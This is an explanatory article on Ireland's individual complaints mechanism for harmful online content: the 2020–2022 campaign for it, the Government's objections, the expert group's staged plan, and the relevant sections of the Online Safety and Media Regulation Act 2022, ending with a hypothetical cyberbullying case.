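# Ireland's individual complaints mechanism for harmful online content

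## The campaign for a right to complain to the regulator, 2020 to January 2022

An individual complaints mechanism for harmful online content lets a person ask a public regulator to act on a particular post, image or account when the platform has not dealt with it. Ireland's Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022 allows the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, to set one up. Children's charities campaigned for it, mostly with cyberbullying in mind. The Government department drafting the law doubted that it could work, and large platforms opposed it. Much of the argument arises because many popular online services have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator supervises some of them on behalf of the whole EU.

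Coimisiún na Meán was established on 15 March 2023, according to the legislative history in the Department of Tourism, Culture, Arts, Gaeltacht, Sport and Media's *Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022*. It replaced the Broadcasting Authority of Ireland and took on online safety as well as broadcasting and video-on-demand. Its first four commissioners included Niamh Hodnett as Online Safety Commissioner. It can write binding online safety codes for the services it designates, send in investigators and seek fines of up to €20 million or 10 per cent of turnover. In 2020 and 2021 the body and its powers were still only proposals, and the people debating them called it the Media Commission.

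Most of those powers belong to systemic regulation, which means supervising a platform's rules, moderation and handling of complaints. A systemic regulator might find that a video service routinely ignores reports of bullying and order it to change, but it would not rule on whether a video about one particular fourteen-year-old should come down. An individual complaints mechanism exists to make that ruling. Systemic regulation can help many users who never complain, but it offers little to someone who has complained without success.

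### What the General Scheme left out

Discussion of an online safety commissioner went back to a 2016 report by the Law Reform Commission, as the Ombudsman for Children's Office noted in *General Scheme of the Online Safety and Media Regulation Bill 2020* (2021). A revised EU directive on audiovisual media then gave the Government a reason to legislate, because it required Ireland to regulate video-sharing platforms established there. In December 2020 Catherine Martin, the minister responsible for media, published the finalised General Scheme, an outline of the Bill in numbered "heads".

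Two heads dealt with complaints. Under Head 52A, the regulator could audit how a platform handled its users' complaints and direct it to change its systems or to remove or restore a single item. Under Head 52B, it could take "super-complaints" about recurring problems from nominated bodies such as expert charities. An individual could write to the regulator, and the letter might inform an audit, but the regulator could respond only at the level of the system. Campaigners objected that a bullied child had no way to trigger the regulator's power to have a single post removed.

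The Children's Rights Alliance, an umbrella body of more than 100 Irish organisations, led the campaign. In its *Submission to the Joint Oireachtas Committee on Media, Tourism, Arts, Culture, Sport* (8 March 2021), it asked the committee, which was examining the General Scheme, for an individual complaints mechanism and cited research from Dublin City University's Anti-Bullying Centre. Of the children and young people in that research, 28 per cent had been victims of cyberbullying during the Covid-19 lockdown and 50 per cent had seen it happen to others. Two thirds of those aged 14 to 16 reported significantly more cyberbullying on private messaging services such as WhatsApp. The General Scheme covered encrypted private messages only if the material was illegal, so a complaints mechanism attached to this Bill would have missed a good part of the bullying those teenagers reported.

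The Children's Rights Alliance set out the legal argument in its *Online Safety Individual Complaints Mechanism Concept Paper*. It relied on a 2018 recommendation by the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, that children should have an effective remedy when someone infringes their rights online. The remedy can be removal of unlawful content, an apology, reinstatement or compensation, and the process should be quick and child-friendly. The Alliance thought super-complaints fell far short of this. The General Scheme set no threshold for making one, and a charity that received a child's complaint would have had no power to act on it.

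### The Alliance's model

The Alliance set out its alternative as a sequence of steps in the concept paper, with some further detail in a flow chart, the Children's Rights Alliance's *Proposed Individual Complaints Mechanism*:

1. The person reports the content to the platform through the platform's own procedure.
2. The platform has to respond within a deadline that the Online Safety Commissioner sets in codes.
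3. If the platform misses the deadline, or its response is unsatisfactory, the person can complain to the Commissioner.
4. The Commissioner's office makes a preliminary examination. It checks that the matter falls within its remit and that the platform has had its chance, and it redirects complaints that fail either check.
5. The Commissioner investigates within a limited time, dealing with both the platform and the complainant, and tries to get the matter resolved.
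6. Failing that, the Commissioner issues a binding decision, which can include a takedown order.
7. If the platform does not comply, the Commissioner can ask a court to enforce the decision. A complainant or platform unhappy with how the Commissioner reached it can ask a court to review it.

A user could complain to the Commissioner only about a platform, not about another user. The Commissioner would look only at whether the platform had handled the user's report in line with the law and the codes. This is close to what an ombudsman does, and Ireland's Ombudsman at the time, Peter Tyndall, supported the idea when the Children's Rights Alliance and 15 of its members launched their campaign in July 2021. According to the Alliance's *Individual complaints mechanism needed to protect children and young people online* (2021), he feared that individuals would have no effective way to challenge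 a platform's decision without an independent route of this kind.

### Evidence to the committee

The committee, part of the Oireachtas (the Irish parliament), was carrying out pre-legislative scrutiny, which means taking evidence on the outline of a Bill before the Government publishes the Bill itself. On 12 May 2021, Conor O'Mahony, a law professor and the special rapporteur on child protection, told the committee that the absence of an individual complaints mechanism was "the single biggest weakness in the Bill" (Oireachtas, *General Scheme of the Online Safety and Media Regulation Bill 2020*, 2021).

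The Irish Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (ISPCC), which runs the Childline helpline, gave evidence the next day. Its chief executive, John Church, described a teenage girl who had contacted Childline. She felt driven to self-harm by bullying across several platforms, and she had got little redress through their reporting tools. Church asked where a child could go when serious harm did not meet a platform's threshold for investigation. The local newspaper The Anglo-Celt reported his argument in *Online safety bill must include independent reporting, ISPCC urge*.

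In a joint statement issued the same day, the Children's Rights Alliance's *Online Safety and Media Regulation Bill needs to mark the end* (2021), Church went further and said that without the mechanism the Bill would be "a retrograde step" for children's rights. That seems overstated, since it is hard to see what existing remedy the Bill would have taken away. Alex Cooney of CyberSafeKids, another charity, added that some families were fighting for up to two years to have content removed. Such cases are good evidence that the gap existed, but they do not show how many children it affected, because they reach charities when something has already gone badly wrong.

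Alicia O'Sullivan, a law student from Cork and founder of the campaign group Safety Over Stigma, described her own experience on 21 July. Someone had opened an Instagram account in her name and posted explicit images of another woman as if they showed O'Sullivan. The Garda Síochána, the Irish police, wrongly told her that this was not illegal. Instagram was at first reluctant to remove the fake account, and it deleted her real one. She partly blamed a lack of human involvement behind the platform's artificial intelligence, according to the hearing's record, the Oireachtas' *General Scheme of the Online Safety and Media Regulation Bill* (2021).

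Her testimony only partly fits the campaign. The fake account was taken down in under 24 hours, though other women had told her they had waited about a week. She herself asked for a helpline, identity checks on new accounts and immediate takedown pending review. Committee members raised the complaints mechanism, and Louise Crowley, a law professor appearing with her, argued for it, saying that a traumatised person should have a clear way to complain to an Irish body whose job is to protect users. O'Sullivan's case does show a need that the campaign mentioned less often, which is getting back an account that a platform should not have deleted.

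### The committee's report

The committee published its findings on 2 November 2021 in the Oireachtas' *Report of the Joint Committee on the Pre-Legislative Scrutiny* (2021). Although eight of its fourteen members came from Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, both in government, the committee disagreed with the Department on this point. The fourth of its 33 recommendations was that the Bill should provide for an individual complaints scheme. The fifth was that the scheme should respond to the needs of children and other vulnerable groups and include effective takedown procedures. The sixth would have made social media platforms report to the regulator every quarter on how they handled complaints.

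Industry had argued against an individual complaints mechanism. Facebook Ireland told the committee that only a systemic mechanism could work at the platforms' scale. Technology Ireland, an industry body, thought that individual cases would draw the regulator's resources away from problems affecting everyone. Twitter was concerned that notice-and-takedown regimes push platforms to remove material pre-emptively to avoid liability. Most of those who gave evidence nevertheless saw the lack of an individual complaints mechanism as a significant weakness. The Data Protection Commission, which itself takes complaints from individuals about multinationals based in Ireland, was among the mechanism's supporters.

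The committee left the design of the complaints scheme almost entirely open. It set no time limits and did not settle who could complain or how serious the harm would have to be. The General Scheme excluded defamation and breaches of privacy, data protection, consumer and copyright law from harmful content, and the committee's seventh recommendation was to remove those exclusions. That might have made the complaints scheme harder to run, because people could then have complained about angry reviews and disputed photographs.

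### The Government's objections and the replies

Martin had given her reasons in the Dáil, the lower house, while the hearings were still going on. She expressed "serious doubts" about the mechanism's effectiveness in a written answer on 1 June 2021 (Oireachtas, *Legislative Programme*, 2021), and gave a fuller list of reasons in another answer on 15 June (Oireachtas, 2021).

The most common objection was the volume of complaints. Martin wrote that the quantity of online content "would overwhelm even the best resourced regulator". The campaigners replied that the regulator would see only complaints that the platforms had failed to resolve. O'Mahony wanted the law to require platforms to run proper complaints systems, which would filter out most cases. "We want as few people as possible using an individual complaints mechanism," the Alliance's Julie Ahern told the radio station SPIN South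 West.

Campaigners could also point to Australia, where an eSafety Commissioner had taken individual complaints since 2015. Toby Dagg, who ran the office's investigations, told the committee that it had received 186 complaints about child cyberbullying in its first full year and 934 in 2020-21. He credited the high legal threshold of harm, and the requirement to complain to the platform first, with keeping the numbers down. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said she had heard "the same fear-mongering" at the start, but her office had "never been overwhelmed". This experience answers the objection as Martin first put it, because the amount of content online was a poor guide to the number of complaints. It is less reassuring about growth, since complaints had risen fivefold and Inman Grant said that few young people report to a government body at all.

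The question of complaints from across the EU is harder to answer. Inman Grant compared Australia's 26 million people with Ireland's 5 million and concluded that the task "would not be intractable". Martin used the EU's population of 450 million. The choice between the Irish and EU figures matters more than anything else in the exchange. The ISPCC had referred the committee to the Australian office's total of 17,965 reports of all kinds in 2019-20. At the same rate per head, Ireland would produce about 3,500 reports a year, which an office could plausibly handle, and the EU about 310,000. In its concept paper, the Alliance did not address the EU figure or state whether the mechanism would be open only to people in Ireland.

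Martin also objected that fair procedures would require the regulator to hear the person who uploaded the content as well as the person complaining about it. The Alliance's answer was in the design of its model, which treated the complaint as one about the platform's conduct, so the Commissioner would deal with the platform and the complainant. But a takedown order affects the uploader too, whoever the complaint is formally against, and the flow chart does not include the uploader, even at court review. The concept paper has replies to Martin's other three objections of 15 June but none to this one.

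The same objection also concerned speed, because hearing everyone takes time and a bullied child needs the post removed quickly. The Alliance proposed a time-limited investigation but did not specify the limit. Australian practice was a better answer to the objection. Inman Grant said that her office resolved as many cases as it could co-operatively, keeping its legal powers in reserve, and that one major platform had removed content within 12 minutes. If most cases end that way, few need a formal decision, although contested cases would still be slow.

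The other two objections concerned who should handle complaints. Martin thought it inappropriate to send potentially criminal content to a civil regulator instead of the Garda Síochána. The Alliance replied that the preliminary examination would screen out anything beyond the Commissioner's remit. That reply was not quite adequate, because criminal content was one of the General Scheme's categories of harmful content, and the Alliance's own flow chart lists it as something a person could complain about. Martin also feared that platforms would pass their difficult cases to the regulator. The Alliance had a stronger answer to this objection, because its model required the platform to deal with the complaint first and then opened its handling to outside review, which gives a platform a reason to handle complaints properly.

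### The Bill of January 2022

The Government approved the Bill for publication on 12 January 2022. It contained the codes and the super-complaints but no individual complaints mechanism, an omission the Irish Examiner covered that month in *Lack of complaints mechanism a 'major gap' in plan for online regulator*. In 2020 Martin's Department had called the idea unfeasible. But she now said, "If it can be done, it will be done," and promised that an expert group would report within 90 days, as The Irish Times reported in *Individual complaints mechanism for online content to be examined*. She still doubted the comparison with Australia, because Ireland might be responsible for 450 million people.

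Officials repeated the commitment before the committee on 19 January. The Department of Tourism, Culture, Arts, Gaeltacht, Sport and Media's *Opening Statement* (2022) said the minister intended to address the mechanism as the Bill passed through parliament. According to the Oireachtas record, Martin told the Dáil the next day that the remaining problems were volume, the EU-wide role, due process and how quickly the Commissioner could reasonably decide. She no longer mentioned her earlier points about criminal content and about platforms passing on their work. In a companion answer, also in the Oireachtas record, she said any change would come by amendment at Committee Stage, when members go through a Bill in detail. The Bill began its passage in the Seanad, the upper house, on 25 January, one day after she set up the expert group.

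## The expert group's plan of 2022

Catherine Martin asked the expert group to decide, within its 90 days, whether it was practicable to include an individual complaints mechanism in the Bill and, if so, how it should work. Isolde Goggin, a former head of Ireland's Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, chaired the group. The Government of Ireland's *Minister Martin establishes online safety expert group on individual complaints* names the other five members: Brian O'Neill, an academic expert on children's online safety; Ana Niculescu, chief executive of Hotline.ie, where people in Ireland report illegal content; Ronan Lupton, a senior barrister; Baroness Kidron, chair of the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation; and Peter Tyndall, by then the former Ombudsman.

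At least two of them had already taken a position. Tyndall had backed the charities' campaign in 2021, and Lupton had warned the parliamentary committee about the volume of complaints. *Response to Expert Group consultation on an individual complaints mechanism* (2022), by Dublin City University's Anti-Bullying Centre, University College Dublin's Centre for Digital Policy and the children's charity ISPCC, cites Lupton's warning.

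The group first met on 31 January. It spoke to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the Canadian ministry responsible for online safety and the Irish Data Protection Commission. It also put eleven questions to the public between 28 February and 21 March, and the Government of Ireland's *Consultation on an individual complaints mechanism* asked people to limit their answers to practical issues. The report is dated May 2022. Martin told parliament on 21 June that she was reviewing it (Oireachtas, 2022), and she published it on 20 September.

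### The design and the reasons for it

The group concluded that a mechanism was feasible, subject to conditions. The Government of Ireland's *Report of the Expert Group on an Individual Complaints Mechanism* (2022) made 12 recommendations and named nine "dependencies", or conditions for success. The Government's news service, MerrionStreet, summarised the main ones in a press release.

Under the plan, people would have to exhaust the platform's own complaints process before going to the regulator, unless the circumstances were exceptional. This kept the first responsibility with the platform and was the group's main way of limiting the number of complaints the regulator would receive. It was also the least controversial choice. The Children's Rights Alliance had included the same requirement in its own model, and the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, in its *Response to the Online Safety Expert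 Group on an Individual Complaints Mechanism* (2022), asked for an avenue of appeal that only complex or badly handled cases would need.

The Law Society of Ireland agreed in its *Online Safety and Media Regulation Bill* (2022) that it was "simply not feasible" for the regulator to assess a huge number of complaints. It also proposed that platforms notify the regulator whenever they received a complaint in one of the most serious categories, give a date for finishing their investigation and then report the outcome. The regulator would then hear about a serious case even if the victim gave up after the first refusal. Ireland's health and social care inspectorate already used a similar system.

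The choice of which content to cover was more contentious. The Bill divided harmful online content into two categories. The first, "offence-specific" category was tied to a list of 40 criminal offences. The second, "non-offence-specific" category covered cyberbullying, the promotion of eating disorders, and the promotion of suicide or self-harm or instructions for either. Content in the second category counted as harmful only if it also posed a risk to someone's life or a reasonably foreseeable risk to their physical or mental health. The expert group recommended that the regulator sort incoming complaints, handle those about the second category, and refer others to the right body, such as the Garda Síochána.

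Goggin told RTÉ that the mechanism was for material that is not criminal but can still be "really really harmful", and that its main purpose was to get that material taken down (*New online media regulator to hear individual complaints from 2024*). A teenager whose bullies stay within the law can only turn to the platform, while someone reporting a crime can also go to an investigating body. Limiting the mechanism to non-criminal material also answered Martin's earlier objection to sending potentially criminal content to a civil regulator.

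The plan went against what the charities had asked for. The Alliance, the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre and the domestic abuse charity Women's Aid wanted every category covered, with police involvement where there was a crime. Women's Aid had the most to lose, because complaints about sharing intimate images without consent, a crime in Ireland since 2020, would go to the Garda Síochána. Its *submission to the Online Safety Expert Group on the individual complaints mechanism* (2022) argued that prosecutions are slow and sometimes never happen, while the images go on spreading. The charity wanted victims to be able to go straight to the regulator, as they can in Australia, and platforms to take disputed images down while someone decided the case.

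The line between the two groups is also awkward for bullying. The listed offences included harassment, so the scheme could exclude the worst bullying because it was a crime. Goggin's partial answer was that a matter could come back to the regulator if the investigating agency did not deal with it. That would have helped someone like Alicia O'Sullivan, whom the police had misinformed about the law. It would help less if the police accepted a victim's case and then took a year to investigate, unless the rules set a short deadline after which a case counted as not dealt with.

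The group also wanted the mechanism to be structurally separate from the regulator's systemic work. The Irish Times, in *Online regulator should take complaints from public, report recommends* (2022), quoted the group as "strongly of the view" that complaints should have their own staff and funding, so that a surge in complaints could not take resources from the regulator's other work. Technology Ireland had raised this problem in 2021. Most of the submissions instead asked for a single Online Safety Commissioner over both functions. The Children's Rights Alliance's *Submission to Online safety expert group on an individual complaints mechanism* (2022) gave the best reason for this, that complaints left unresolved by platforms show a regulator where its codes are not working. The two positions are compatible if the complaints function has its own staff and funding but shares its findings.

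The Alliance had changed its position on fair procedures and now gave the uploader a part in the process. Its March 2022 submission proposed that, where content was harmful but not clearly illegal, both sides should get notice and time to reply, and that the uploader, "who may themselves be a child", should have an accessible appeal. This deals with the fairness objection but makes the process somewhat slower. One of the expert group's dependencies is relevant to this trade-off: the regulator should have enough discretion to handle and conclude complaints in whatever way it thinks most appropriate. It could then settle easy cases by contacting the platform and keep a full procedure for disputed ones.

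### Four stages, and why they ruled out an early start

The group did not want the regulator to open for complaints at once. It set out a sequence:

1. The regulator makes online safety codes on how platforms handle complaints, and applies them.
2. It monitors whether platforms comply, for at least 12 months.
3. It develops a first complaints scheme for one or more kinds of non-offence-specific content, cyberbullying for example, where the content relates to a child.
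4. It publishes a work plan for getting from there to the full mechanism. The Irish Times and RTÉ both described this as a three-year plan.

Goggin told RTÉ that the group feared "a huge wave, on day one" of complaints. It expected the codes to reduce the number considerably, because platforms would have to resolve more cases themselves. The Irish Times quoted the group's concern about a "reputational risk to Ireland" if such a prominent regulator seemed to underperform.

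Another reason to put the codes first is that a rule requiring people to exhaust the platform's process makes little sense until someone has set out what that process is and how long it may take. Without a deadline, a platform could keep a complaint open indefinitely and the user would never qualify to take it further. The campaigners in the Alliance also relied on such deadlines in their own model, so it could not have started on the regulator's first day either. The year of monitoring would give the regulator better information about likely demand, but an appeal system does not require it, and children with unresolved complaints during that year would have nowhere to take them.

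The stages also had to wait for a regulator, and in September 2022 the Bill was still before the Dáil. Martin told RTÉ that if the regulator was in place early in 2023, the codes would take "a little while" and the monitoring a year, which pointed to a start in the middle or at the end of 2024. Even a start at the end of 2024 would leave only about twelve months, besides the monitoring year, to recruit staff, designate services, write the codes, bring them into effect and then design the scheme. Martin also intended an industry levy to be in place before the mechanism began.

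Besides handling complaints, the new body would regulate broadcasters and be Ireland's coordinator for the Digital Services Act, the EU's new law on online platforms. According to the Oireachtas record, Martin told the Dáil on 21 September that the body would need at least 160 staff quickly and perhaps 300 in the longer term.

The plan set a minimum period for stage two but, in the Government's summary, no deadline for any stage. A slow start on the codes would therefore delay every later stage, and the regulator could follow the plan for years without taking a complaint.

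### Thin evidence, and the Australian figures

How much of this caution was necessary depended on how many people would complain. The joint submission by the DCU Anti-Bullying Centre, the UCD Centre for Digital Policy and the ISPCC acknowledged that nobody knew. Although the ISPCC had campaigned for the mechanism, it joined the other two in warning that answers to the group's questions would be backed by "limited real world data". The three organisations had seen positive accounts of the Australian scheme from Australian officials, but no independent evaluation of whether it worked. The industry had supplied little evidence on the size of the problem. The other obvious comparison was the Data Protection Commission, which acts in effect as regulator for the whole EU. The three organisations described it as overwhelmed, despite resources of more than €19 million for 2021.

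More Australian evidence is available now than the group had. The news service MLex's *Child cyberbullying complaints in Australia rise 26% in 2024–2025 financial year* (2025) reports 2,693 complaints about the cyberbullying of children in 2023-24 and 3,406 in 2024-25. The second figure is more than three times the 934 of 2020-21. Of the 2,978 valid complaints in the calendar year 2024, 46 per cent concerned children aged 13 or under, according to eSafety (2025).

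Complaints from adults have grown too. eSafety's *LOG 183 Document Set* (2026) gives 2,644 complaints about adult cyber-abuse in 2022-23, 3,642 in 2024-25 and another 2,666 in the last six months of 2025.

These are still small numbers for a national office. Applied to whole populations, the 2024-25 rate for child cyberbullying would mean about 650 complaints a year in Ireland and about 59,000 in the EU, or nearly 370 for each of the 160 staff that Martin first envisaged. The group's decision to begin with children looks sensible in either case, because an all-purpose scheme would probably attract many times more complaints. But it leaves open whether the office would serve Ireland or the EU. The consultation included a question about how to deal with volume if the mechanism were open to users throughout the EU. The Alliance repeated its answer that platforms should filter out most cases.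 Women's Aid accepted that hosting the companies' headquarters gave Ireland a duty to users in other countries, and suggested charging the companies for it.

In 2024-25 the Australian office received 3,642 complaints about adult cyber-abuse and sent platforms 219 notifications. eSafety's *LOG 164 Document Set* (2026) records that it had sent 601 two years earlier, when it received fewer complaints. Most of the work is probably in assessing complaints that never lead to a removal request, and a regulator has to do this even if the legal threshold is high.

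The office rarely uses its formal powers over intimate images. Between 2021-22 and the end of 2025 it made 10,237 informal notifications and issued 22 formal removal notices, according to the first of those document sets. An informal request needs far less procedure than a binding order, so this is good support for the expert group's view that the regulator should have discretion over how it handles a complaint. However, informal requests depend on platforms being willing to co-operate.

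*Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (Rickard, 2024), which the Australian government published in 2025, later provided the kind of independent assessment the Irish researchers had lacked. It recommended keeping the schemes for child cyberbullying, adult abuse and intimate images, and strengthening them in places. Delia Rickard, who led the review, judged informal requests the quickest way to get harmful material removed. She also concluded that Australia's approach, including takedown, "has not been able to cope with the scale of problems" online, and recommended a general duty of care on platforms, which is a form of systemic regulation. Her case for keeping the schemes rested partly on the "heartbreaking stories" she had heard, so it is better evidence of the need for the schemes than of their success rate.

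Rickard's findings support both parts of the Irish plan, systemic rules and individual complaints, but cast some doubt on their order. Ireland proposed to get the systemic rules working first. Australia had started with individual complaints, and Rickard was now urging it to strengthen its systemic rules. Australia's experience suggests that a complaints office can be useful while systemic regulation is still weak, at least when the office serves a single country.

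Other differences limit the comparison. The Australian law protects only people who ordinarily live in Australia, while the Irish scheme might not have such a limit. Australia's schemes also cover adults and intimate images, which Ireland's first scheme would leave out. The Data Protection Commission is closer to the Irish regulator in its EU-wide role, but it is also an imperfect guide because people can complain to it about any company's use of their personal data without having to show a risk to life or health.

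### EU law and the reactions of September 2022

Besides raising doubts about volume, the joint submission said it was unclear how the mechanism would fit with the Digital Services Act, then close to completion. It passed on a warning from the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland that an Irish scheme might need substantial rewriting once the EU law applied. A takedown order removes one post without changing the system that promoted it, and the submission also asked whether a focus on single items of content distracted from the way companies' AI and machine learning systems amplify harmful material.

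They still supported an appeal to the regulator. They proposed that a child should be able to complain alone and anonymously, through instructions a child can follow, and that complainants should supply evidence such as screenshots of reports the platform had rejected. Anonymity is hard to combine with such evidence, since a platform can hardly check an earlier report without knowing who made it. They also suggested using fines on companies to compensate people who had suffered significant harm, and judging the mechanism partly by interviewing people who had used it.

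Charities welcomed the plan when Martin published it. John Church of the ISPCC told The Irish Times that it was a "hugely positive day" for child victims of cyberbullying. Tanya Ward, chief executive of the Children's Rights Alliance, called the recommendation "a landmark change". Alex Cooney of CyberSafeKids said the mechanism was "not a silver bullet" but was an extremely welcome step.

The industry's position was less clear. In January, Technology Ireland's *Sector concerned by lack of urgency in timeline for OSMR* (2022) called for faster progress on the Bill, a systemic approach and alignment with the Digital Services Act. In September, Technology Ireland (2022) welcomed the report and said that companies needed time to review the details. This response committed the companies to very little, but the plan put systemic regulation first, which gave them a good part of what they had argued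 for in 2021.

The group had also drafted heads of legislation, an outline of the clauses the Bill would need. By 21 September Martin had sent them to the Government's legal drafters, and she told the Dáil she intended to bring the resulting amendments at Committee Stage.

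## What the 2022 Act provides

Martin brought the complaints provisions to the Dáil committee that went through the Bill line by line on 25 and 26 October 2022. Most of them were in one amendment, No. 118, which added eight sections, 139R to 139Y. The numbering follows that of the Broadcasting Act 2009, which the Bill amended.

The Oireachtas' *Online Safety and Media Regulation Bill 2022* (2022) records that the chair allowed Imelda Munster, a Sinn Féin deputy, only a few questions on the second evening because the committee had discussed the amendment on the first. Munster asked what the sanctions were, which other bodies could receive complaints and whether the committee would get copies of the schemes. Martin replied that sanctions went "up to and including fines", that the other bodies could include the Garda Síochána and the data protection regulator, and that Coimisiún na Meán would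 lay its schemes before both Houses. Munster also asked whether only people in Ireland could complain. "It could also be the EU for video-sharing platforms," Martin said. The argument about the volume of complaints had depended on this question, which the Act does not clarify. None of the eight sections limits complaints to people living in Ireland.

The committee agreed the amendment. Its summary, *Select Committee on Tourism, Culture, Arts, Sport and Media has completed its* (Oireachtas, 2022), described a legal basis for phasing in the mechanism "in the coming years". According to the Oireachtas timeline, the Dáil passed the Bill on 30 November and the President signed it on 10 December. On 6 December, Martin told the Seanad that the amendments "hew closely" to the expert group's recommendations, apart from legal adjustments (Oireachtas, *Online Safety and Media Regulation Bill 2022*,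 2022). This fairly describes the general design, but the details differ more than she suggested, mostly in the complainant's favour.

### What counts as harmful

The Department of Tourism, Culture, Arts, Gaeltacht, Sport and Media sponsored the Act. Section 139A defines harmful online content and keeps the Bill's two kinds. Schedule 3 lists the offences for the offence-specific kind, and Martin increased the list from 40 entries to 42 by adding two for online flashing. The list also includes harassment, sharing intimate images without consent, and threatening or grossly offensive messages. Content covered by the list counts as harmful without any further test.

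Content in the other categories, such as bullying, must also give rise either to "any risk to a person's life" or to a reasonably foreseeable risk of significant harm to a person's physical or mental health. The threshold is very low for risks to life and fairly high for risks to health. In either case, a complainant does not have to show that the harm has already happened. The Act does not define bullying, but the category also covers content by which a person "humiliates another person", so a single video could probably qualify even without earlier attacks.

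Whoever decides whether content falls into a category applies the balance of probabilities, which means it must be more likely than not that the content does. When the committee discussed the flashing offences, Munster worried that a sender could escape by claiming to have meant no distress. Martin answered that a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a decision to take content down needs only the lower standard. The regulator could therefore treat a post as harassment even if no court had convicted anyone. The subsection on proof mentions only the categories, but the regulator would presumably apply the same standard to the risk test.

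Section 139A has no list of exclusions like the one in the General Scheme. It hardly needs one, because content such as an angry review is outside the definition of harmful online content unless it fits a listed category. The regulator can propose new categories, but each needs the Government's approval and a vote in both Houses.

### Getting a complaint considered

A person can complain under section 139R only on the ground that harmful content is available on a designated online service. Users cannot complain that a platform wrongly deleted their post or account, so Alicia O'Sullivan could not have used the mechanism to recover her Instagram account.

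Section 139S requires the complainant to have complained to the platform more than two days earlier. If the platform runs a complaints process under an online safety code, the complainant must also have taken reasonable steps to use it during that time. These conditions are much less demanding than the expert group's requirement to exhaust the platform's process, and a platform cannot block a complaint by leaving the user's report open for weeks.

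The regulator can also waive all three conditions where it thinks that appropriate. The group would have allowed this only in exceptional circumstances. The drafting is slightly inconsistent, because section 139V requires every complaint to contain evidence that the conditions are met, which someone asking for a waiver cannot supply. A scheme would have to work around this.

On offence-specific content the group had advised the regulator to refer complaints elsewhere and concentrate on the remaining categories. The Act lets the regulator consider these complaints itself, but only after a referral:

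1. It brings the complaint to the attention of the Garda Síochána or another appropriate body.
2. It tells the complainant and the platform that it has done so.
3. If it went to the Garda Síochána, it waits until they say that they do not intend to take any action, or any further action, about the content's availability on the service.

This is close to Isolde Goggin's earlier statement that a matter could come back if the investigating agency did not deal with it. The Act puts that route into law, which partly meets what Women's Aid wanted for victims of image abuse. However, the last step has no deadline, and the regulator's power to waive conditions does not cover it, so a slow reply from the police would hold up the complaint.

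Whether the regulator can act during a criminal investigation depends largely on the meaning of "availability". On a natural reading, the Garda Síochána could pursue the person who posted an image and still tell the regulator that they will not act on its presence online, which would allow the regulator to proceed. If the police instead treat the two as one matter, the image might stay up until the prosecution ends.

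### What the regulator can do

Under section 139T, the regulator can send the complaint back to the platform with advice, guidance or support, pass it to another body, or issue a formal notice about the content. It can dismiss the complaint if the content is not harmful or is already gone, or if the complaint is frivolous or vexatious. A scheme can add further actions. If none of these seems appropriate, the regulator must still give the complainant whatever advice or support it thinks fit. The expert group had asked for roughly this discretion.

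When choosing, the regulator must consider the rights of the complainant, the uploader, the platform, its users and any person the content is about. Section 139U also lists the interests of any child involved, the level of risk, and the desirability of resolving the complaint efficiently. A scheme must let the uploader make representations. This requirement addresses Martin's 2021 objection about fair procedures, which the campaigners' first model had not resolved.

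Section 139ZZD provides for the formal notice, called a content limitation notice. The Department of Tourism, Culture, Arts, Gaeltacht, Sport and Media already had this power in the Bill, under another number, before the complaints amendments. For offence-specific content, the notice requires the platform to remove the item or disable access to it. For other harmful content, it can instead require the platform to limit availability, for instance by restricting the item to adults, adding a warning or no longer recommending it.

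Before the notice binds the platform, the regulator must allow at least 28 days for submissions. The platform must take reasonable steps to get a copy to the uploader within two days. The regulator then confirms the notice, with or without changes, or revokes it. If it confirms the notice, it sets a date for compliance. The platform or the uploader can appeal to the Circuit Court within 28 days of receiving the confirmed notice. The Act gives complainants no such appeal, so anyone whose complaint the regulator dismisses would presumably have to seek judicial review.

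A platform that ignores a confirmed content limitation notice without reasonable excuse commits a category 3 offence, the lowest of the Act's three grades. The penalty is a class A fine of at most €5,000, which is negligible for a large platform. The Act's multi-million-euro fines are for other listed breaches, such as breaking an online safety code. Another deputy, Gary Gannon, was troubled by the Act's prison terms and wanted managers to be liable only for "wilful" neglect, but those terms do not cover ignoring a notice either. They apply when a company disobeys an order to end a breach that a court has already confirmed. The regulator must also publish confirmed notices, and the publicity may be a greater deterrent than the fine.

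The notice must state where it applies. Martin told the committee that this would depend on the notice's legal basis, and that a notice about provoking terrorism, an offence under EU law, would apply across the EU. A notice about bullying might bind the platform only in Ireland.

The regulator can issue one of these notices in an investigation "or otherwise", so it could act without a complaints scheme if, for example, a teacher or a charity drew its attention to a bullying video on a designated service. The scheme would add a procedure for individuals, with conditions they could meet and a duty to tell them the result. The notice power appears to have been available since 15 March 2023. The Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), an updated text of the amended law, gives that date for the neighbouring section on publishing notices, which the same provision added to the law.

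### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a video posted on a video-sharing platform shows classmates mocking Aoife, a 14-year-old girl. She reports it on Monday morning and has heard nothing by Thursday morning. The example also assumes, hypothetically, that the regulator has a complaints scheme covering bullying on this platform. Without one, her complaint would fail under section 139R before anyone watched the video.

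Aoife has waited three days without a reply, which satisfies the waiting period in section 139S. If the platform has a complaints process under a code, she must also have made a reasonable effort to use it. A comment under the video asking the uploader to delete it would not be enough. Having her mother write to the regulator for her would create a problem, because the Act requires "the complainant" to have complained to the platform, and Aoife made that complaint. Her mother could report the video too and wait another two days, or ask the regulator to waive the condition.

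Under section 139V, a complainant has to describe the content and where it is, prove that they reported it, and say which category of harmful content they think it belongs to and why. A colleague told the Seanad that Senator Alice-Mary Higgins had reservations about the last requirement. Choosing and justifying a category is a lot to ask of a distressed teenager. A form with a few plain options would help, and the Act leaves the regulator free to design one.

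Most complaints like this would probably fail the risk test. The video humiliates her, so it easily meets the category requirement, but she also has to show a foreseeable risk of significant harm to her health. Cruel comments, a large audience at her school or a letter from a counsellor would each support that. If the video had merely embarrassed her for an afternoon, the regulator would dismiss the complaint. If she had talked about suicide, the lower threshold of any risk to life would apply.

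If the video instead shows her undressing in a changing room, it may fall under one of the intimate-image offences, and the regulator would have to contact the Garda Síochána or another appropriate body first. The more serious video could therefore easily stay up longer than the milder one.

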